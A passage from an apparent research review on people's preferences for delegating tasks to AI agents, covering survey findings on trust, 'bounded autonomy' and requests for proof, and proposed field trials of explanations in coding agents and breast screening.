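People also rated how much the AI should lead if it shared the task with a person. The average was 2.65 on a five-point scale, slightly below the middle. They trusted a human worker (3.41) and a human-AI team (3.43) about equally, and an AI alone less (3.02). Wheeler and colleagues cite a similar earlier result from Shao and colleagues, who asked workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Those workers most often preferred an equal partnership, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

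Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. With other factors held constant, people who rated their trust one point higher wanted 0.47 points more automation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted to delegate more of it, while those who feared their lives would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. But each person gave all these ratings in one sitting, so someone who felt positive about a scenario may simply have rated everything about it highly.

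When people accepted at least some AI involvement in a task, they also described in their own words how the AI should do it. Two thirds of these answers (66.2%) asked for help or collaboration, and 48.0% asked the AI to carry something out. Wheeler and colleagues see a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One person wanted an agent to act autonomously but seek approval for major changes. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final decision. Many people therefore either took that control for granted or did not think about it.

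Even fewer answers, 3.3%, asked for sources, reasons or proof that the AI had done what it was told. This is weak evidence that people don't want explanations, because the question was about how to do the task, and most people would not think of explanations unless prompted. When asked directly, the health professionals in the triage simulation did call explanations important. One survey respondent wanted the AI to cancel a subscription and then show proof that it had done so. This request for a record of the result, not a reason, gives a better idea of what people may want from an agent that acts for them.

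### From stated preferences to behaviour

The survey is most useful for comparing tasks because the same people judged all nine areas. The gap between travel and mental health therefore does not come from asking different groups. A company automating emotional support should expect more resistance than one automating bookings.

The survey by Wheeler and colleagues is a poor guide to how much people will delegate once they have an agent. They point out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that people may change their minds after experiencing real errors or benefits. Experienced Claude Code users gave automatic approval about twice as often as new users, which suggests that preferences can shift with use. The survey's participants were also unusually familiar with AI, with more than half using language models every day. Their answers about money show how loosely hypothetical judgements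 can relate to real choices, since the one-time payment they said they would make for an automated service had a median of $10 and a maximum of $200,000.

An agent that allocated decisions according to such answers could also allocate them badly. In the triage simulation with lay participants, people's stated values did not predict how they placed patients. In the experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people who chose what to delegate made poor choices.

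### The missing comparison

Studies of real use can reveal effects that short experiments often miss. A participant who triages 16 patients with an agent doesn't have time to become as inattentive as a programmer who has approved hundreds of requests. Laboratory studies also seldom show how much depends on a default setting, because the researchers choose the setting and every participant keeps it. Only a trial that follows women for two years can count the cancers that screening missed.

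The field evidence does not compare groups who differ only in the explanation they see, as many of the experiments on advice do. If results improve after an organisation introduces a system that gives explanations, the improvement may therefore come entirely from the system itself rather than from its explanations.

Such a trial would be difficult in breast screening if it measured interval cancers. In the Swedish trial, a 12% reduction could have been due to chance even with 106,000 women, and an explanation would probably have a smaller effect than the whole system. Researchers could instead measure a more frequent event, such as a radiologist accepting a mark that turns out to be a false alarm.

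Coding agents would be easier to test, because they already consult very many people. When an agent leaves a choice to the user, the developer could have it explain in one sentence why it is asking, but only for a random half of users. How often users later undo what they approved, and how often they catch a harmless error planted by the developer, would be better measures than the approval rate. The same test could cover decisions the agent makes without asking, by giving half of the users a short list of those decisions and counting how many they reverse.
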